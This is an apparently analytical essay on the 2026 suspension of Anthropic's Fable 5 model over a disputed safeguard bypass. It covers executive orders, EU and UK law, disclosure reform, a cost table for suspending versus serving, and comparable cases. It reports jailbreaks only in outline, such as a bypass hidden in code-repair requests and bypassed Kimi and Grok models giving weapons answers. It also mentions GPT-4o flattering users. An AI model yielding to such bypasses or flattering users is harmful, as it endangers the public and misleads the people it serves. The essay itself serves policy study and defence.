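Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that was supposed to make government testing voluntary. Section 3 of that order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told several agencies to design, within 60 days, a framework that developers could choose to join. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model", give the government access before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

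The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of cyber abilities. The government can have access to these models for up to 30 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note from a Washington lobbying firm, reports that a rejected draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14.

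Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licences, permits or clearance before release. But section 5(a) preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The department could therefore require a licence for Fable 5 without breaching the text of the executive order, as long as export law gave it the power. Companies that had read the order as a promise of voluntary cooperation could still feel misled. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that developers now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model.

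The framework would not have settled the Fable 5 dispute, because it covers testing before release, not what should happen when someone reports a bypass in a model the public is already using. Testing can reduce the number of such reports, but the agencies' testing of Fable 5 before launch did not prevent this one.

The clearinghouse in section 2(d) covers only part of this gap. The order gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form it with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. It is a voluntary arrangement with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to prevent duplicate scanning for software flaws, confirm the flaws that scans find, and decide which patches are most urgent.

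If someone used a bypassed model to discover a new flaw in hospital software, the clearinghouse would be a sensible place to report it. But the bypass itself is a flaw in a developer's safeguards, which section 2(d) doesn't mention. Amazon's report would have given the clearinghouse little to do, since it described no new flaws in real software.

The limited release of GPT-5.6 was an early trial of the voluntary approach. OpenAI called it a short-term step while the company worked with the administration on the executive order's framework and a repeatable process for later models. But Axios reported that OpenAI considered the government's reviews unsustainable, so a company can join a voluntary process and still find it too burdensome to repeat.

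In the White House accord of 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other technology companies agreed with Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is another voluntary arrangement. It isn't legally enforceable, and it doesn't change what the Commerce Department can order.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request that the developer of an AI model reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. If the developer doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

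The Commission could not have used this power against Fable 5 in June, because enforcement began on 2 August 2026. If it had been available, the Commission could have started with a structured dialogue and made any repair that Anthropic offered legally binding. Except in urgent cases, the Act generally gives a developer at least ten working days to respond before the Commission takes a measure against it, whereas Anthropic had hours in June. The ordinary procedure would be too slow against a bypass that criminals were already using, so much would depend on how readily the Commission declared a case urgent.

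Testing is voluntary in the UK, so a developer may decline to give UK AISI early access, as happened with Mythos 5.1. The British government therefore depends mainly on cooperation when it wants a safeguard fixed.

It also has little control over whether a US model stays available. *Who pulls the plug* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, observes that a legal dispute inside the United States was enough to remove a product on which British organisations relied. It adds that most contracts let AI providers suspend service to comply with the law, so customers may have few remedies. The firm advises companies to plan for losing a model with 48 hours' notice or less. The government has announced a £500 million fund for British AI, but no domestic model could replace Fable 5.

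### Proposals for a legal process

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* lists the risks he wanted tested: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the others. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

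Anthropic would benefit from such a law, because it would make one-off orders harder to issue and bind the company's competitors too. But Amodei made the proposal before the shutdown, so it wasn't just a reaction to losing a product.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, makes a similar case from outside the industry. In *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs*, Gold quotes her as saying that national security demands discretion, and that June was striking for "the absence of any meaningful process". Tillipman also warned that governing this way could help cause the kind of catastrophe or abuse that leads to heavy regulation.

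Process matters because a developer can't plan around a standard that changes with the president's opinion of the company. In an interview published a week after the order, Trump said he no longer saw Anthropic as a national security threat: "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe." Negotiations may have reassured him, but Fable 5 still had no new classifier then.

There is a serious case for giving officials discretion in an emergency. If attackers were using a universal bypass to shut down hospitals, officials should not have to wait for a hearing before acting. Some of the evidence might be secret, and revealing it to the developer could expose an informant or a surveillance method. Legislators also can't list every dangerous ability in advance, because new models keep acquiring them. The officials who acted in June may have believed they faced something close to such an emergency, and export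 control gave them a way to act that evening.

These points justify a fast order more than an open-ended one. A statute could let officials impose an emergency restriction immediately but make it expire after about seven days unless they showed evidence to an independent reviewer with security clearance. Officials would give the developer a written description of the bypass and of the test its repair had to pass. They would also have to choose the narrowest measure that dealt with the danger, such as sending all cybersecurity requests to the fallback model. That might have kept Fable 5 available for other work in June while the two sides tested Amazon's technique.

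The statute should also make officials explain why they act against one developer when others' models can do the same thing. The four members of Congress asked about this in June, including whether the department had evaluated every model against the same standard. If Anthropic's comparisons were right, officials would have had to either restrict several companies' models or accept that Amazon's finding didn't justify restricting Fable 5.

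Congress may be slow to create such a process. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress leave AI to sector regulators rather than create a single rule-making body. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS, an existing agency, could place models above certain technical thresholds in a temporary export-control category called 0Y521. Every developer would then know in advance which abilities worried the government. But the category would control only exports, so Congress or a court would still have to decide whether remote use of a model counts as an export.

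## Whether to keep serving the model while the report is disputed

No statute specifies what an American developer must do in the hours after a disputed bypass report, and a court would take months to decide. Before anyone has settled how severe the bypass is, the developer has to choose whether to keep the model running while engineers check or suspend some or all of the service until they finish. In June 2026, people who largely agreed about what Amazon's researchers had done disagreed about which to choose, mostly because they feared different mistakes.

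### Close the gap or withdraw

The strongest argument for David Sacks's position starts from Anthropic's own words. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April because of what it could do. In its launch post for Fable 5, the company wrote that the cyber and biology abilities of Mythos-class models posed "a substantial risk of uplift" to malicious users. By that account, only the safeguards made a public release acceptable. Once a trusted tester gets past one of them, the developer no longer has that reason to think the release is safe, so it should close the gap or take the model down.

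This argument doesn't depend on the demonstration having been harmful. A classifier rates how dangerous an exchange looks, and it probably can't detect whether the flaw involved is already in a public database. A technique that works on known flaws might therefore work on unknown ones too. Anthropic answered that the technique had reached only into the safety margin. Tests on harder material could have shown who was right, but nobody published any in June.

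As a general rule, though, "any gap" covers too much. 0DIN counted 130 working jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.7, 91 in Opus 4.8 and 11 in Fable 5 before the suspension cut its testing short. If Anthropic had taken Fable 5 offline for 14 days per jailbreak, one after another, the model would have been unavailable for five months. 0DIN has a scanner to promote, and its count doesn't show how severe the jailbreaks were, but even a much lower count would make the rule unworkable.

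The rule also penalises developers for being candid about risks. A developer that never called its model dangerous would have no duty to withdraw it, even if its safeguards were far weaker. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal bypasses in Grok 4.5 and none in Fable 5, yet Sacks's reasoning applies most strongly to Anthropic because Anthropic had published the warnings. Other developers could decide to test less, or to publish less of what they find. It would be better to base the duty on a model's measured abilities, regardless of what its developer has said about them.

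### A narrow bypass is no reason for a recall

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* argued that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow bypasses, and that government recalls of models over them would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic planned to make bypasses either narrow or very expensive to find, and to use monitoring to catch attackers who succeeded anyway. The plan allows for narrow bypasses, so finding one doesn't show that the plan has failed.

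The company also claimed that its safeguards reduced Fable 5's risks to about the level of models already on the market. If so, a government that recalls Fable 5 over a narrow bypass has no principled reason to keep those models available.

OpenAI's decisions support this argument. UK AISI found universal bypasses of the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, in principle a more serious kind of finding than Amazon's. OpenAI updated the safeguards, kept serving GPT-5.5 and went ahead with the release of GPT-5.6. If a universal bypass doesn't require a withdrawal, a narrow one probably shouldn't either, unless it enables something much more dangerous.

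The weak point is that the developer usually decides what counts as narrow. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to reports but contest the severity, set their own repair dates and don't guarantee that they will act. This is the tester's side of the problem, as Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release. A company that advertises how well its models withstand attack damages its reputation when it admits to a serious bypass. It may also worry that a written record of the danger will help someone sue it.

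None of this shows that Anthropic misjudged Amazon's report. But a developer's claim that a bypass is narrow shouldn't count for much until someone else has checked it. Anthropic left the exploit demonstration out of its first public description, which gave officials who already knew about the demonstration reason to doubt the rest.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an appeal to an independent expert, who would grade the report against published criteria. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to count the decision in published statistics. This would make contesting a report more respectable, because the expert could rule against the developer.

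### Suspend first and argue afterwards

In *The Once And Future Fable #2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) called the government's request "unjustified and nonsensical and rushed". He still thought that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 offline once it was clear that officials wouldn't change their minds.

His reason was the habit it would establish. Sooner or later a developer will insist that its model is fine and be badly wrong. That developer will keep serving the model unless it is used to suspending even for requests it thinks are foolish. He would have the developer argue first, and would end the voluntary phase of the suspension once it was clear that the government wasn't going to relent soon.

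Voluntary suspension lets the developer decide what goes offline, a practical advantage that he doesn't stress. In June, Anthropic could in principle have suspended Fable 5 alone and left Mythos 5 running for the defenders in Project Glasswing. The order that followed covered both models and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

thezvi also criticised how officials asked. Bessent's reported remark to Amodei about a bad decision could have meant anything from disapproval to an imminent ban. If officials had said plainly that the model was going offline that day one way or another, thezvi guesses, Amodei would have agreed. It is only a guess, but it costs a government nothing to state what it wants offline, for how long, and what will happen if the company refuses.

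The developer also has to be reachable. A person close to Anthropic told Politico, as quoted by thezvi, that officials first asked for Amodei at around noon and had him on the phone within 75 minutes, and that the company offered other senior leaders in the meantime. That is a quick response from a chief executive, but it would be slow if attackers were using the bypass to drain bank accounts. A policy of suspending first would work better if a duty officer could suspend the model without having to reach the chief executive.

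### What defenders lose

Katie Moussouris objects that withdrawing a model harms security as well as business, because defenders lose a tool while attackers can still use foreign models and models with downloadable weights. In June she expected many of those models to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months.

Moussouris had seen broad controls backfire before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among more than 40 countries, added "intrusion software" to its control lists. According to Luta Security, the wording was so broad that it also covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response. Moussouris served on the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for defensive work.

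Her argument is strong against a long withdrawal over a bypass that mostly unlocks defensive work, which is how she read Amazon's report. It is weaker for a severe bypass, since attackers would then have the same model as defenders. It also gives little reason to avoid a single day offline. Fable 5's users still had Opus 4.8 in June, so they lost only the difference between the two models, which matters most on difficult code.

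### A decision example

Invented numbers can show what the choice depends on. Suppose that withdrawing a model does 10 units of harm a day through lost work, lost sales and unrepaired flaws. Keeping it running does 1,000 units of harm a day if the bypass is severe and none if it is minor. Fixing the bypass takes 14 days, and one day of checking reveals whether it is severe.

| Policy | Cost if severe | Cost if minor | Expected cost at a 5% chance of severity | Expected cost at 0.5% |
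|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve throughout | 14,000 | 0 | 700 | 70 |
| Withdraw throughout | 140 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Serve during the check, then withdraw if severe | 1,130 | 0 | 56.5 | 5.65 |
| Suspend for the check, then return if minor | 140 | 10 | 16.5 | 10.65 |

The two policies that include a check do better than the two that ignore what it would reveal. The developer should suspend the model during the check if there is a 5% chance that the bypass is severe, but keep serving it if the chance is 0.5%.

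The two checking policies differ only on the first day, because after that the developer knows whether the bypass is severe and withdraws the model for the other 13 days only if it is. If p is the chance that the bypass is severe, serving the model on the first day has an expected loss of 1,000p, and suspending it has a loss of 10. These are equal when 1,000p = 10, so the break-even point is p = 1%.

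Two honest parties can therefore read the same report and want opposite things. Suppose the developer puts the chance that the bypass is severe at 0.5% and officials put it at 5%. Suspending for the day is then 5 units worse than serving by the developer's estimate, but 40 units better by the officials' estimate. If the suspension really lasts only a day, the developer loses little by deferring, even if it is sure it's right. This is probably the best argument for suspending first, and it doesn't depend on the officials being better judges.

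### Where the assumptions fail

The first assumption to drop is that the check is quick. Each extra day of checking adds a fixed amount to the expected loss from suspending and a fixed amount to the expected loss from serving, so the break-even chance stays at 1%, but the total at stake grows. If checking takes all 14 days, suspending the model for the check loses 140 units, the same as withdrawing it throughout. A developer that believes the chance is 0.5% would then be giving up 140 units to avoid an expected loss of 70.

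In June the technical check was much faster than the political one. By its own account, Anthropic had compared the report's results with those of other models by the evening of 12 June, but its review with the government and Amazon took about two weeks. So Anthropic had some reason to fear that a suspension "for a day" would last until officials felt satisfied, with no test to settle the matter. A request to suspend is much easier to accept if it includes an end date and the result needed to restore the model.

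Withdrawing a model after a severe finding would be less disruptive if the repair were faster. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic took longer with its June classifier, though it may have needed the time to limit false alarms and satisfy the government's testers.

The 1,000 units should include only the harm that attackers couldn't have done with other tools. If Anthropic's comparison was right and complete, that figure was close to zero for Amazon's technique, and no probability of severity would justify even one day offline. If the true added harm were 50 units a day, the break-even point would be 20%. Secrecy also lowers the expected harm. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that attackers learn a confidential technique during the check, a severe bypass does an average of 100 units of harm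 a day, and the developer should keep serving the model unless the chance of severity is above 10%. Moussouris would assign more harm to taking the model offline. If a day without it does 50 units of harm because flaws go unrepaired, the break-even point is 5%.

Officials could answer that 1,000 is far too low. Bessent was worried about the financial system, and an attack that stopped payments across a country might be rated at 100,000 units a day. The break-even point would then fall to 0.01%, and almost any unexplained report would justify a pause. The example can't settle which figure was right for Fable 5, but it does show that the decision depends mostly on how much harm the technique adds, how likely that harm is and how soon anyone could find out, rather than on whether the technique is "really a jailbreak".

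#### Requests made in bad faith

The example also takes the request at face value, though sceptics had grounds to question it. Amazon had competing interests, and CNA's *Why the US government shut down Anthropic’s latest Claude AI model*, a commentary by the academic Francesco Bailo, traces the administration's conflict with Anthropic back to early 2025. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, quoted by thezvi, observed that the reporting mentioned only senior White House officials taking part in the decision, not experts from CAISI or the NSA.

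If compliance is automatic, requests become an easy way to hurt a company, and more of them will be baseless. Suppose officials make 20 requests over some years and one concerns a severe bypass. With the numbers above, suspending the model for each check leads to a total loss of 330 units, compared with 1,130 for continuing to serve it, so deferring saves 800. Now suppose automatic compliance attracts 180 more requests, all baseless. The loss from suspending rises to 2,130 units while the loss from serving stays at 1,130, so deferring is now worse by 1,000 units.

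This is a real objection to thezvi's rule, but a fairly simple condition would meet most of it. The developer could promise in advance to suspend the model for a short, fixed period if a technical body that has seen the prompts asks in writing. An official acting on a grudge would find it harder to get such a body to sign a request than to phone the developer. A request from anyone else would still start an urgent check, while the model ran under restrictions.

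#### What each response teaches

Precedent is the hardest effect to quantify. When a developer suspends a model on request, other developers learn that this is normal, which will be valuable when one of them is wrong. Officials also learn that they can remove a product without giving reasons. When a developer refuses and loses its product that evening, as Anthropic did, the industry learns much the same lesson, but more harshly, because the officials still gave no reasons and the company also got the blame.

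Based on what is public, Anthropic probably had the better technical case on 12 June, but it probably should have offered to suspend Fable 5, or at least its code repair, for a day or two while CAISI ran the comparison with GPT-5.5. Officials might have refused or kept extending the suspension, but Anthropic would then have had a much stronger complaint, and there would be no public dispute over whether its chief executive refused to do anything. The accounts of those calls conflict, so he may have offered something like this.

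### Steps between serving and withdrawing

Partially restricting the model during the check can be better than either serving it in full or suspending it. Suppose that a restriction causes a loss of 2 units a day and prevents 90% of the harm from a severe bypass. If the developer restricts the model during the one-day check and withdraws it only if the bypass proves severe, the expected loss is 13.5 units at a 5% chance of severity and 3.15 at 0.5%. Both are lower than the figures for serving or suspending. The restriction is the best choice for any chance of severity between about 0.2% and 8%.

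Whether a real restriction prevents 90% of the harm depends on what failed. The security vendor Penligent describes three different failures that people call "jailbreak success". In one, the model follows a hostile instruction but a filter stops the answer. In another, the system blocks the forbidden text but lets the model take a dangerous action with a tool. In the third, the system detects the attack but reveals sensitive information in its warning. Turning off the tool would be a good response to the second failure but would not help with the third.

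Making the classifier's thresholds stricter is the fastest option for engineers. It works well when the classifier already found the technique somewhat suspicious, but badly when the technique looks innocent, such as a request to fix some code.

The developer can keep the risky abilities available to **verified users only**. OpenAI does this through its Daybreak programme, whose Daybreak Red tier offers specialised models to people authorised to do vulnerability research and test exploits. One of these models, GPT-5.6-Cyber, refuses fewer high-risk requests than the public version. A developer can't set up such a system at short notice, as Anthropic found when it had no way to check nationality. Stolen logins remain a problem, but a few thousand known accounts are much easier to monitor than hundreds of millions of users.

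The developer can switch off the model's tools and leave the chat running. A bypass is often far more dangerous when the model can run code, browse the web or edit files. Switching off these tools will immediately affect customers who have built products on them, but not most people who use the model to write or study.

**A developer can use the fallback model for a whole subject.** Anthropic did this for biology when it launched Fable 5, so that users in other fields didn't have to wait for a better filter. It still does this for part of cybersecurity. On a help page, Anthropic tells users of Fable 5 and 5.1 to expect high fallback rates even though the models can assist with routine security tasks.

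This last step would have been harder to apply to the Amazon finding than it sounds. Sending every question about hacking to Opus 4.8 wouldn't have stopped a request to fix some code, because that request doesn't mention hacking. Anthropic would have had to send all code repair, and perhaps all programming, to the fallback model. That work is a large share of what people pay for, though the model would still have been available for law, medicine, research and ordinary writing.

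These steps only give the developer more time to resolve the dispute. The developer should publish what it has restricted and when it will review the restriction. Otherwise, users will assume that the model has got worse, and officials will assume that the developer hasn't acted.

### How other companies responded

Several well-known withdrawals and restrictions look like the Fable 5 case at first glance, but most of them didn't involve a bypass.

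| Case | The problem | Was it a bypass? | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | The data protection authority objected to OpenAI's use of personal data and its lack of age checks | No, a privacy dispute | Blocked users in Italy for about four weeks |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | An update made the model flatter its users | No, a fault in the model | Went back to the previous version |
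| Grok image editing, January 2026 | The tool made sexualised pictures of real people | Mostly no, users could simply ask | Limited the tool to paying users, then blocked such edits |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Officials had security concerns about an unreleased model | No, a precaution | Released it first to a small group |
| Kimi, July 2026 | A testing firm got past the safeguards on two models | Yes | Reviewed the findings and talked to the firm |

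OpenAI began to roll back the GPT-4o update three days after releasing it. That was easy because the previous version was ready and did nearly everything users wanted, and because nobody disputed the fault once people had seen the model's answers. Developers of a model like Fable 5 can at least keep the previous model and the previous version of each safeguard ready to run, though rolling back doesn't help if the same bypass works on the older version.

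The Grok case is the clearest example of disabling one feature. xAI kept the chatbot running while regulators in several countries pressed it over the images. It first restricted the tool to subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse it but didn't change what they could do. Only the later block on editing real people into revealing clothing addressed the harm. A partial restriction should target the harmful use itself, which a paywall mostly doesn't do.

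In Italy, OpenAI complied first and negotiated afterwards, much as thezvi recommends. The authority had listed the changes it wanted, and the service returned after OpenAI added privacy information and age checks. OpenAI could also limit the shutdown to one country, which wouldn't have satisfied the order Anthropic faced, because that order was about nationality.

GPT-5.6 is the closest political comparison, though not the closest technical one. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy made the request. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, the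 administration approved customers case by case and hoped intelligence agencies would spot threats before hostile users got the model.

OpenAI agreed to the arrangement, which it described as voluntary, and then publicly objected to government previews becoming a lasting requirement, as Fortune (2026) and The Free Press Journal reported. The limited release was also easier for OpenAI than a withdrawal would have been, since nobody had yet built a product on the model. This is a good reason for governments to raise concerns before a launch, when a two-week delay disappoints customers but doesn't break anything they rely on.

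Companies have responded differently to reports of actual bypasses. Anthropic contested the jailbreaker Pliny's claim to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence of a universal bypass, including redacted proof that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, he received only an automated reply, so he never learned whether xAI investigated. Sacks's rule was aimed at a company that disputed a bypass's severity, but it is worse for everyone when a company doesn't answer at all.

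The most recent of these cases concerns the Chinese developer Moonshot. In July 2026 the British testing firm Mindgard got past the safeguards on two of its models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, and obtained answers about biological weapons and contract killing, according to LB.ua's *Китайські моделі ШІ Kimi розповіли дослідникам як створити біологічну зброю* (2026), which relays a BBC report. Geekweek's *Złamano zabezpieczenia Moonshot AI. Modele Kimi zaczęły planować cyberataki i groźne działania* says Mindgard told Moonshot at the end of July, and a description of the weakness without the details needed to repeat the attack came out in September. Moonshot then told the BBC that it was reviewing the findings and its own tests generally showed high refusal rates.

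Mindgard hadn't established whether the biological information would work, so the severity was as uncertain as it had been in June. It also said that a bypassed Kimi K2.6 might be able to run code and connect to the internet. A developer could switch off both capabilities while it investigated. Neither report mentions a suspension or any restriction, though Mindgard had told the company two months earlier.
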